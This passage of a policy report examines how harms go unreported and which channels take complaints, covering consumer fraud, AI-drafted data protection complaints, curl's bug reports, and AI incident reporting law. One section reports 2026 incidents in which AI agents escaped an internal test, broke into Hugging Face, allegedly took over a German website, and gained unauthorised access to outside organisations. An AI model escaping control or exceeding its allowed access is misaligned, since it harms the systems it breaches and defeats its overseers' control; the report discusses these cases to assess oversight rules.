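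Real cases can differ even more than these. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (Raval, 2018) examines nine frauds for which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Raval works, had the companies' customer records. This let him compare the victims with the people who complained to government agencies or to the Better Business Bureaus, private bodies that handle consumer disputes. In one case, more than 12 million people lost roughly $40 to $90 each, and the authorities received 4,271 complaints, or 0.35 per 1,000 victims. In another, 1,801 people lost about $2,800 each on a supposed business opportunity, and there were 259 complaints, or 144 per 1,000 victims. The larger fraud had almost 7,000 times as many victims but only about 16 times as many complaints.

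According to *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, around 20% of people cheated by a fake debt-relief service complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, compared with fewer than 1% of those who bought a fraudulent weight-loss product. The size of the loss probably explains much of this difference, but some frauds are also harder to recognise. Someone who doesn't lose weight, for example, may well blame their own willpower.

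Even Raval's lowest rate probably understates the problem. He included only frauds that the FTC had already pursued and that had drawn at least 150 complaints, so a fraud that nobody reported could not appear in his study.

### Who complains

Raval also found that complaints underrepresented victims in areas with more Black or Hispanic residents. As the share of Black residents in a ZIP code rose from 0% to 100%, the number of complaints per victim fell by 61%. The equivalent fall for Hispanic residents was 43%. The effect was statistically significant in six of the nine cases for Black residents and in five for Hispanic residents.

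Complaint totals alone would not show this. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, a separate study by Raval of millions of complaints, found more complaints per head in heavily Black communities than elsewhere. Both results can be true if people in those communities suffer much more fraud and report a smaller share of it. Raval estimates that a complaint from a majority-Black area should count about twice as much as one from a typical area for complaints to reflect the number of victims.

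The reason for the gap is less clear. Not knowing where to complain doesn't seem to explain it, because the gap did not shrink when people lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out. Distrust of government is not a good explanation either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureaus showed the same pattern. Raval suspects lower trust in society generally, but his evidence for this is indirect, and his data covered areas rather than individuals.

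People in poorer areas can also get less from the complaints they make. In *The Financial Restitution Gap in Consumer Finance*, Haendler and Heimer (2021) examined complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that passes complaints to financial companies and records their answers. Low-income and Black areas sent in the same share of complaints as better-off areas, but their complaints were 30% less likely to get money back from the company. The gap was small under President Obama and grew under President Trump, so it may depend partly on how companies expect the regulator to behave.

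Different groups also complain about different things. The CFPB (2021) found that poorer areas and those with more minority residents complained more about credit reports, while a larger share of complaints from richer areas were about taking out a loan. In 2020 complaints about new loans rose sharply, mostly in richer areas. A regulator that followed this trend would have shifted its attention to the problems of better-off people.

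To correct for under-reporting, Raval needed a list of victims, which regulators seldom have. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) presents a method that doesn't need one. The paper uses 223,416 requests about street trees that New Yorkers made to 311, the city's service for reporting problems such as potholes and fallen trees. A neighbourhood may make few requests because its trees are healthy or because its residents don't bother to report problems. The paper uses duplicate reports to distinguish between these explanations, since the total number of requests is not enough to do so.

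The first report shows that a problem exists. Liu and colleagues then counted how many more reports arrived before the city inspected or repaired the tree, up to a time limit. If people report a problem independently and at a steady average rate, that rate is the number of further reports divided by the total time in which they could have arrived. The average wait for a first report is 1 divided by the rate. For example, if 50 broken branches each stay in place for 10 days after the first report and attract 100 further reports in total, the rate is 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 a day. A newly broken branch would go unreported for five days on average.

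The full model also adjusts for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and how dangerous an inspector thought it was. The estimated wait for a first report of a hazardous tree is 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage involving roots, sewers or pavements, it is 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. The wait is about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan, but about fifty times as long for root damage as for a hazardous tree. Root damage is reported later partly because it is less urgent. City inspectors also pointed out that it is often underground, where few residents can see it.

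Areas with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents reported problems faster. Each association was modest, but reporting delays added to the city's slower responses. The most dangerous problems typically took two days from start to finish in Manhattan and fourteen in Queens.

The method works for public problems that people encounter independently. Liu and colleagues note that it is hard to apply to private ones, such as bedbugs in a flat. Most harm from chatbots and credit scores is also private, because each person sees only their own conversation or score. A developer that records which reports concern the same bug could still use duplicate reports to estimate how quickly users report a common bug.

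### When victims see the harm but not its cause

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows that an algorithm can stay hidden even when the harm is severe and obvious. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials checked the applications it rated as riskiest. The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of benefits, which drove some into serious debt.

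These parents knew that something had gone wrong, and many of them objected or went to court. But they could not see the score or what had gone into it, so almost none of them could trace the harm to the model, and they complained about the repayment demands instead. Thousands of these complaints did not by themselves reveal that nationality had affected who was checked. It took years of work by journalists, lawyers and members of parliament to show how the system treated people, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, because harsh rules let officials reclaim a whole year's benefit over a small mistake.

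In other cases people do not notice anything. Tobias Keber, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, gave the example of someone who switches off GPS before using a travel app. The app can still estimate their location from their IP address, the number that identifies their internet connection. Keber said reported data breaches worried him less than unreported ones, according to heise online's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*.

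### The surge in AI-drafted complaints

Many problems go unreported. Even so, many European data protection authorities received a record number of complaints in 2025 and suspected AI tools were the reason, according to Coin-Deleau's *EU privacy watchdogs tackle surge in AI-driven GDPR complaints* (2026). The figures below for Hesse and Baden-Württemberg come from heise online, Hamburg's from MLex's *Hamburg data watchdog received 'exploding number of complaints,' 2025 report says*, and Spain's from apd.cat's *A 64% increase in leak claims* (2026).

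| Authority | Received in 2025 | Change from 2024 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 16,160 | +45% | Complaints and requests for advice |
| Spain | 30,931 | +64% | Complaints |
| Baden-Württemberg | 7,673 | over +90% | Complaints |
| Hesse | 6,070 | +58% | Complaints |
| Hamburg | – | +60% | Submissions |
| European Ombudsman | 3,490 | +54% | Complaints about EU bodies |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | 2,858 | +331% | Complaints, including those outside its remit |

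The rise continued in 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* (2026) reported that contacts with Ireland's Data Protection Commission in the first months of the year were 60% above their 2024 level. The Irish Examiner's *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (2026) reported that by June the commission expected more than 20,000 cases for the year.

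The evidence that AI caused the rise is mostly circumstantial. Irish officials recognise some AI-drafted complaints because people paste in the chatbot's whole answer along with their own question. The authority in Hesse says chatbots often recommend it as a free point of contact. But none of these authorities seems to have published an estimate of how many complaints AI helped to write.

Actual breaches of the law could have become more common too. One rough check is the number of data breaches that organisations report, since a person's use of a chatbot should not affect it. In Ireland these reports fell by 16% in 2025, while in Baden-Württemberg they rose by almost 20%, far less than complaints did. This suggests people became more willing or able to complain, although organisations under-report their own breaches.

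Complaints rose more on some topics than on others, and a general increase in AI use does not fully explain the difference. In Hesse, complaints about credit agencies more than tripled, from 503 to 1,613, while those about video surveillance and about employees' data each rose by 83%. Hesse supervises the credit agency SCHUFA, so people may have had a particular reason to complain there. Chatbots may also be more likely to recommend a complaint to someone who asks about a bad credit score.

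### More valid complaints, lower precision

The clearest figures on noise come from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. It has no power over private companies or national authorities. It received 555 complaints outside its remit in 2024 and 2,725 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It links the increase to AI tools that may send people to the wrong office. Its name may also mislead people, since it sounds like the authority for the whole of Europe.

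Complaints rose from 663 in 2024 to 2,858 in 2025, while admissible complaints rose by 23%, from 108 to 133. The admissible share was 17% in 2023, 16% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The share that was both admissible and well founded must be lower still, because an admissible complaint can turn out to be unfounded. But some complaints outside the remit may describe real breaches that another authority could act on.

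Precision therefore fell by more than two-thirds in a year when the office received more admissible complaints than in either of the previous two. Whether that made its work harder depends on how long a misdirected complaint takes to handle. The office answered all 2,725 of them. At ten minutes each, that would have taken about 450 hours, or roughly a quarter of one person's working year. A complaint that looks valid but rests on an invented fact could take days.

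Admissible complaints alone were enough to create a backlog. The office closed 79 of them in 2025, two more than the year before, and had 180 open at the end of the year. Better filtering would not have cleared the backlog unless it freed a lot of staff time.

The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about poor administration by EU bodies, had a milder version of the same problem. Complaints rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Complaints to European Ombudsman jump by 54% in 2025* (2026), which quoted an explanation that AI tools were suggesting the office to people. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) reported that inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492. That is about one inquiry for every seven complaints in 2025, compared with one for every five or six in 2024. Most of the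 complaints were outside the Ombudsman's mandate, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*.

In Ireland, the share of useful complaints fell much less. According to the Data Protection Commission, 3,385 of the 16,160 cases in 2025 went on to the complaint-handling process, 27% more than in 2024. They made up 21% of all cases, down from about 24%. The Commission covers private companies, so a chatbot that recommends complaining to it is more likely to be right.

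The problem in Ireland is the authority's workload. It closed 11,734 cases in 2025, 12% more than in 2024, but received about 4,400 more than it closed. In 2024, the difference was about 600. Roughly a quarter of its 295 staff deal with complaints directly. The commissioners also say that AI has made the documents longer and more complicated, so staff have to work out what a person is complaining about.

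Even valid complaints can be a poor guide to where data protection is worst. The Irish authority found that most complaints about access requests grew out of some other dispute, such as one with an employer or one over money or bad customer service. The company may still have broken the law in these cases. But a company that handles data badly and treats its customers well will probably attract fewer complaints than one that handles data well and treats its customers badly.

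### Does AI help people who could not complain before?

The best evidence comes from the United States. In *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 complaints made to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) from March 2015 to March 2024. They used software to estimate how likely it was that AI wrote each complaint, and counted as AI-written only those that scored at least 99%. Hardly any complaints scored that high before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so false positives were rare. By March 2024, 9.8% did. At first, AI use grew fastest in areas where more people spoke a language other than English at home.

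Companies offered money or another remedy for 49.3% of the complaints that AI had probably helped to write, against 39.9% of those that people had probably written alone. This comparison could mislead, because people who use AI may differ from those who don't. Shin and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of AI help using differences between areas in internet access and in the languages people speak at home. These differences affect how many people use AI, but should not otherwise affect how a company responds once the analysis accounts for things like income. The researchers estimated that AI help raised the chance of a remedy by 6.9 percentage points.

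That method fails if the same local differences affect companies' decisions in some other way. The researchers found no sign of this in complaints from before ChatGPT, but something else could have changed in those areas afterwards. They also ran three experiments in which a total of 1,010 people read complaints and rated how likely they would be to offer compensation. When ChatGPT had improved the writing without changing the facts, ratings rose by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in two experiments and by 0.17 in the third, where the edited and original versions were equally long.

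The people who used AI also appeared to be those who were less likely to get a remedy without it. This supports the view that AI makes complaining fairer, at least for people who already intended to complain. The study cannot show how many people complained only because a chatbot made it possible, since the data include only complaints people sent.

In the experiments, people who read complaints gave more to those that presented the same facts in better prose, so someone who writes badly and has no AI help is still at a disadvantage. Good writing has also become a less reliable sign that a complaint is serious. In Lupia and McCubbins's model of fire alarms, a report is more credible if the reporter had to give something up to make it. A long, orderly complaint used to take an evening to write but can now take a minute. Companies may have learned to give polish less weight since early 2024,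 when the CFPB data end.

### curl's bug bounty

Software developers have had a similar flood of reports, and theirs is further along. Many projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. The curl project, which makes a free program for transferring data over the internet that is used in many phones, cars and televisions, paid between $500 and $10,000 for each flaw, depending on its severity.

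Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the open source project curl, said that about one in six of the security reports it received used to describe a real flaw, but by early 2026 only one in 20 or 30 did. Brockmeier (2026) covered his talk in *Open source security in spite of AI*. One report from May 2025 described a supposedly new kind of attack and included technical output as proof. The output was fake and the function it named did not exist in curl, but Stenberg wasted a lot of time finding that out.

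Stenberg tried several filters. A form asking people whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little better. At the end of January 2026 curl stopped paying for reports, and a few days later Stenberg wrote that the change might not make much difference.

Then the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* in April that 15% to 16% of reports since March had described real vulnerabilities, slightly more than before the flood. Almost every report showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. With twice as many reports, and three to five times the share describing real flaws, curl's developers had six to ten times as many real flaws to deal with.

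The end of the bounty may have helped, but better AI tools seem a more likely explanation. Developers from more than twenty other projects told Stenberg, in what he called an unscientific poll, that they had seen the same trend. Ending the bounty could not have caused the improvement in projects that never offered one or that kept paying.

How precise the reports are also depends on what counts as a real problem. According to Stenberg (2026), until recently about 43% of curl's 2026 reports described an ordinary bug rather than a security flaw. Only about one in six described a real security flaw, but counting the ordinary bugs, most reports pointed to something worth fixing. Similarly, a complaint to a regulator could cite the wrong article of the GDPR but describe a genuine breach.

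Good reports were exhausting too. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had become worried about his working hours (quoted in Willison, 2026). The developers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be sure. The release planned for 14 October was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of which was only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity.

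Data protection complaints may not improve in the same way. A person looking for a flaw in curl has the code, so they or their AI tool can test a suspicion before reporting it. Someone who thinks a credit agency is misusing their data usually cannot check, because the agency holds the records. Complaints sent to the wrong authority should be easier to reduce, since a chatbot needs only correct information about what each one handles. If chatbots get this right, regulators could be in the same position as curl in May, with fewer bad complaints but still too many good ones to handle.

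### What authorities have tried

The Irish authority advises people to send "something short and to the point" and warns them that AI often produces inaccurate or invalid complaints. Its staff now name the specific documents they need so that they don't have to ask several times. A fast-track unit can take cases in which the company has already explained its decision properly.

The European Data Protection Supervisor simplified its procedure for answering misdirected complaints and published clearer information about its remit. The Ombudsman hired an AI officer and set up a taskforce, partly to reduce complaints outside its mandate. In Hesse, where staff numbers have hardly changed, the commissioner has said the authority will have to set priorities and people will wait longer.

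None of these authorities seems to have measured whether its changes worked. Ireland closed 9% more complaints in 2025 than in 2024, but the increase could be due to extra effort as much as to new procedures, and the number of complaints entering the process grew three times as fast. Clearer information on a website may do little for people who go straight to the complaint form on a chatbot's advice.

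Regulators also have fewer options than curl. They cannot stop taking complaints for a month, because the law obliges them to handle complaints, and a rule against using AI would shut out some of the people it helps most. The European Data Protection Supervisor publishes enough data to calculate the share of complaints that fall outside its remit, so its figures for 2026 should show whether that share has fallen. If it has, the office will still have to work out whether its own information or better chatbots caused the drop.

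## Which channels now take reports of AI incidents?

Most of the complaints counted so far went to bodies that deal with data protection, consumer fraud or public administration in general. The EU and California have also set up channels specifically for AI, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. Whether anyone has to report an incident depends on the kind of AI system, the kind of harm and the company involved.

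The EU's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose the Act lists, such as hiring or credit scoring, or acts as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and developers of the most capable ones have extra duties. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which also deal with unsafe toys and machines, supervise most high-risk systems.

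| Channel | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who reads it | What the public sees | Protection or reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Developers of high-risk systems must | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | National authority or AI Office | No routine publication | Authority must act within 7 days |
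| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must | Much the same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under a voluntary code | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | No routine publication | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone may | A suspected breach of the Act | None | National authority or AI Office | The AI Office's final decisions | No right to a decision |
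| AI Office whistleblower tool | People who work for or with a model developer may | A suspected breach of the Act | None | AI Office | Nothing | Anonymity, updates and protection from retaliation |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models must; anyone may | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Protection for employees; no reply promised to the public |
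| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of frontier models must; anyone may | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly report by the office | No reply promised to the public |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may | Harm or near-harm linked to AI | None | The database's editors | Nearly everything | No reply promised |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Software gathers news | Harm or possible harm linked to AI | None | Software | Summaries, labels and articles | Does not apply |
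| AI companies' own forms | Users may | Harmful answers, abuse, security flaws | None | The company | Very little | Varies; often no individual reply |

### What the EU postponed

On paper, Article 73 covers the widest range of harm. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes anything that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the listed results. The law firm notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, which companies have criticised. For example, a breach of the law protecting fundamental rights counts, which could cover a great many ordinary data protection cases.

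In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The regulation cites late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up authorities. In June only nine of the 27 member states had fully named their authorities, according to Forkast.

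Lawyers have given different accounts of how the delay affects incident reporting. Pinsent Masons listed it among the duties the delay would affect, while White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay covers only Chapter III of the Act. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, does not postpone it, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026.

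Both readings lead to much the same practical result. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, and until they apply, it is hard to see which company could be required to report under Article 73.

For some products the gap could last much longer. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore use screening software released in 2026 for years without its developer having to report that it wrongly rejected applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

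When the duty starts to apply, developers that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model will generally report to the AI Office. The office must then pass the information to the authority in the developer's country.

### Three OpenAI incidents

The delay did not affect general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable ones to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents (quoted in act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The AI Office could not enforce this until 2 August 2026.

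The Act doesn't set a reporting deadline in days, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI and Anthropic does. The code allows two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

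Several incidents at OpenAI in 2026 tested these rules. On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that the intrusion came from its own agents, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, had escaped from an internal test.

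OpenAI also told the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argue that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Unreleased models are one likely gap, because the Act's duties mainly apply to models on the EU market. A developer might not have to report an escape that involved only a model it had never released.

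In September the Commission said it was investigating an incident from May in which thousands of OpenAI's agents had allegedly ignored instructions and taken over a German website. The Commission had an incident report from OpenAI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But the public learned about the incident from a separate report published a few days before the Commission's announcement, because the AI Office does not routinely publish what companies send it.

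The Commission got no formal report of a security incident called "RubyGems", after a service that distributes software written in the Ruby language. A spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI may have broken the rule, or judged in good faith that the rule did not apply.

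The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It questioned OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

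*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was asking both companies how many incidents there had been and where the EU was affected. The Commission would already have known this if the reporting duty had worked well. Still, its questions show that an incomplete report can be useful, because the regulator learns from it whom to question.

### Complaints and whistleblowers in the EU

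Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. Unlike GDPR complainants, they don't have to be personally affected, but they also have no right to a decision. The authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work.

The July 2026 regulation made the AI Office solely responsible for most systems that a company builds on its own model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. The Office is also responsible for AI built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X, and can use its investigative powers after an Article 85 complaint. Complainants should therefore not have to wait months while authorities decide which of them will handle a case, as happened with a ChatGPT complaint to European data protection authorities.

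The AI Office does not have to tell the complainant whether it will act, but when a national authority asks it to look into a company, it must answer within four months and report on major developments. A complainant who wants to hear back may do better to persuade a national authority to make the request.

A complaint must also be about a rule that already applies. Someone can complain today about a chatbot that poses as a human, or about a practice the Act bans. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have included AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. A job applicant will have to wait at least another year to complain that hiring software breaks the high-risk rules, but may be able to complain under the GDPR now.

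The AI Office opened a separate online tool for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and still receive updates through the tool. EU whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but only if they learned about the breach through their work. This would normally cover a contractor who tests a model but not an ordinary user, who usually has less to fear from the company.

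### California and New York

As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring them on 1 January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. The law applies to developers of frontier models, which are trained with an extremely large amount of computing power. All of these developers must report incidents, though some of the law's other duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

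SB 53 defines a critical safety incident much more narrowly than the EU defines a serious incident. The term covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered model weights or from a loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

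By this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face probably did not have to be reported, because nobody was hurt. Arnold and Llerena cite it as evidence that the US needs better rules on sharing information about such incidents. Critics object that the law also does not cover disinformation, discrimination or systems that governments use to score people (CalMatters, 2025).

Members of the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES). The form must ask for the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the legal text at Counsel Stack. Outsiders could give the date and description, but they would rarely know whether a company had been using a model internally. To explain why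 the incident qualifies, they would have to apply a legal definition that even a lawyer would find difficult.

The office keeps the reports confidential, and they are exempt from public-records requests. It must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary every year, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. The first is due from January 2027. The office's page gives no figures, so outsiders can't yet tell how many reports the portal has received, if any.

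Employees get more from SB 53 than the public does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report catastrophic risks. Large developers must also let their safety staff report concerns anonymously inside the company and update them every month on its response.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its form has the same four items as California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows, but developers will have 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and IRMI notes that private individuals cannot sue.

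People in New York City can use 311 to complain about hiring algorithms, which a city law regulates. But a state audit in December 2025 found that enforcement of the law was ineffective and that 75% of 311 calls about such tools went to the wrong place, according to Braidwood (2026).

The federal government may still undo some of these state laws. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order can't overturn a state law by itself, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. SB 53 might not need to be overturned, because it lets California accept reports made under a federal standard in place of its own, but the federal government would first have to create such a standard.

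### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a US non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit an incident, usually with a link to a news article or other published account. Editors check each submission and group accounts of the same event under one number, so an incident with heavy press coverage is still counted once. The database contains more than 1,000 incidents.

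It accepts near-harm as well as harm, and anyone can read the entries, both of which are advantages over the official channels. But its editors can't demand a company's records, and it seldom includes events that nobody has written about. A dramatic failure by a famous chatbot is therefore much more likely to appear than a faulty score that loses someone a flat without attracting attention.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, relies on software instead. Its AI Incidents Monitor takes articles from a service that collects news from around the world. Software picks out those that seem to concern harm from AI and groups articles about the same event. It labels the event an "incident" if harm has happened or a "hazard" if it could happen, writes a summary, and assigns categories such as the industry and the people affected.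 The software can cover far more news than a few editors could read.

The OECD monitor's June 2026 entry, *Surge in Complaints Over AI Data Privacy Violations in Berlin*, covers 2025 complaint figures from the city's data protection authority. Complaints had risen sharply against companies that used AI, for example in debt collection and customer service, without telling people enough about it. The monitor labelled this an incident because the use of AI had "directly led to violations of data protection laws and rights".

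The label has some basis, since according to the summary, investigations found companies processing data without properly informing people. But the entry covers a year's complaints about several companies, not one incident, and the monitor's totals count it the same as a single car crash. The entry doesn't name any company or AI system, and its summary gives only the year. The entry's categories include both prediction and chatbots, presumably because the complaints covered both.

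The monitor also misleadingly dates this incident to June 2026, when the press covered the figures, although the events took place in 2025. A rise in complaints may partly reflect a greater willingness to complain, which other German authorities attribute to chatbots. If so, the monitor could record more AI incidents because more people were using AI to write to regulators.

The OECD marks the summary and the explanation as AI-generated and says that the monitor's content does not represent its official views. The monitor is useful for finding examples, but its totals are a poor measure of whether AI is becoming more harmful. This matters for the EU because the European Commission wants incident monitoring under the AI Act to match the OECD's framework "wherever possible", according to its draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025). Shared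 definitions would make reports easier to compare, but a count of news stories would still not be comparable with a count of reports that companies must file.

### Reporting to the company

The nearest channel for most users is a button under the chatbot's answer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let people mark an answer as bad and add a comment. Their makers also have forms or addresses for abuse reports, privacy requests and legal complaints, and they pay outside researchers who find certain security flaws. Researchers who report a flaw can normally expect a reply, while users who click a thumbs-down button normally get only an automatic thank-you.

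Little is known about what companies do with these reports. Companies publish some figures on the accounts they ban and the child abuse material they report, but none of the main chatbot makers seems to publish how many users report harmful answers, or how often a report leads to a fix. The known cases are not encouraging. OpenAI sent Arve Hjalmar Holmen a template reply after ChatGPT called him a murderer. Judge Conway let Megan Garcia sue Character.AI over alleged defects that included the lack of a way to report problems.

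These buttons and forms matter because a user's message may be how a company becomes aware of an incident, which is generally when the legal deadlines start. The EU's code of practice therefore asks developers to tell users and others where they can report incidents, and to look for incidents in the press and public databases. If a serious report goes unread among millions of comments about tone and spelling, the official who should receive it may never hear of it.

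The new EU ban on sexual images made without consent gives user reports more weight. A company whose general image tool can produce such images must have adequate safeguards and, under the regulation, is expected to correct "observed or reported misuse". A record of ignored reports could therefore become evidence against the company. Because Grok's images appear on a public platform, the EU's Digital Services Act also requires X to tell people who report illegal content what it decided.

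### Harms without a channel, and harms with several

The nurse whose colleague caught the dangerous dose a chatbot suggested would still have few places to report the error. A general chatbot is not usually a medical device or a high-risk system, and since nobody was harmed, the error does not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident. It also falls far short of a critical safety incident in California. The AI Incident Database would consider it if someone had published an account. Otherwise, she could only use the company's feedback button.

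If someone dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, whether the company must report it may depend on where the person lived. In the EU, the death could count as a serious incident if one of the most capable models indirectly contributed to it, and the developer would then have ten days to report it under the code. In California it almost certainly would not count, because the company had not lost control of the model and the harm was not on a catastrophic scale. The reports due under the state's law on companion chatbots will cover crisis referrals, not individual deaths. Families in the US can complain to the Federal Trade Commission or sue.

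People whom an algorithm wrongly turns down for a job or a loan also lack good channels for complaints. In the EU they can complain under the GDPR if they find out what happened, but the AI Act's high-risk rules do not help them yet. California's portal is not meant for such cases, and the rules for frontier models do not cover a small developer whose software screens applicants, however many people it rejects.

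A large cyberattack, by contrast, can require reports to several offices at once. Suppose that in 2027 an American company loses control of a frontier model, which breaks into a European hospital, exposes patient records and causes a death. The company would have to report to the AI Office within two to ten days under the code, to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or sooner if more lives were in danger. The hospital would have 72 hours to report the data breach to its data protection authority, and would probably have to tell a cybersecurity agency too. Each office would receive a different account of the same event, written before anyone fully understood it, and nothing seems to require the American and European offices to compare them.

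## What do aviation, medicine and car safety teach about sorting reports?

The AI channels are too new for anyone to tell how well they turn reports into findings. Aviation, medicine and car safety have sorted reports for decades. Aviation experts read every report, and drug regulators also use statistics to pick out unusual patterns. The US car regulator relied on one employee to choose which complaints to examine further, and it missed a defect linked to more than 110 deaths.

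### Aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew told their company about a dangerous incident, but the industry had no way to share the warning with other airlines, according to NASA (2021). In December, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

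NASA runs the system because the FAA can punish pilots. The FAA recognised that this power would discourage people from reporting, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics voluntarily send reports to NASA, often about their own mistakes. NASA keeps their names confidential, and the FAA has agreed not to seek the reports for enforcement. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their certificate if they reported it within ten days. The violation must also have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found another by the same person in the previous five years. This immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

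Two analysts then screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts come from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports about the same event and choose which ones to study in detail. They may phone the reporter to clarify something, so reports are confidential but not anonymous at first. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the part of the form with the person's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

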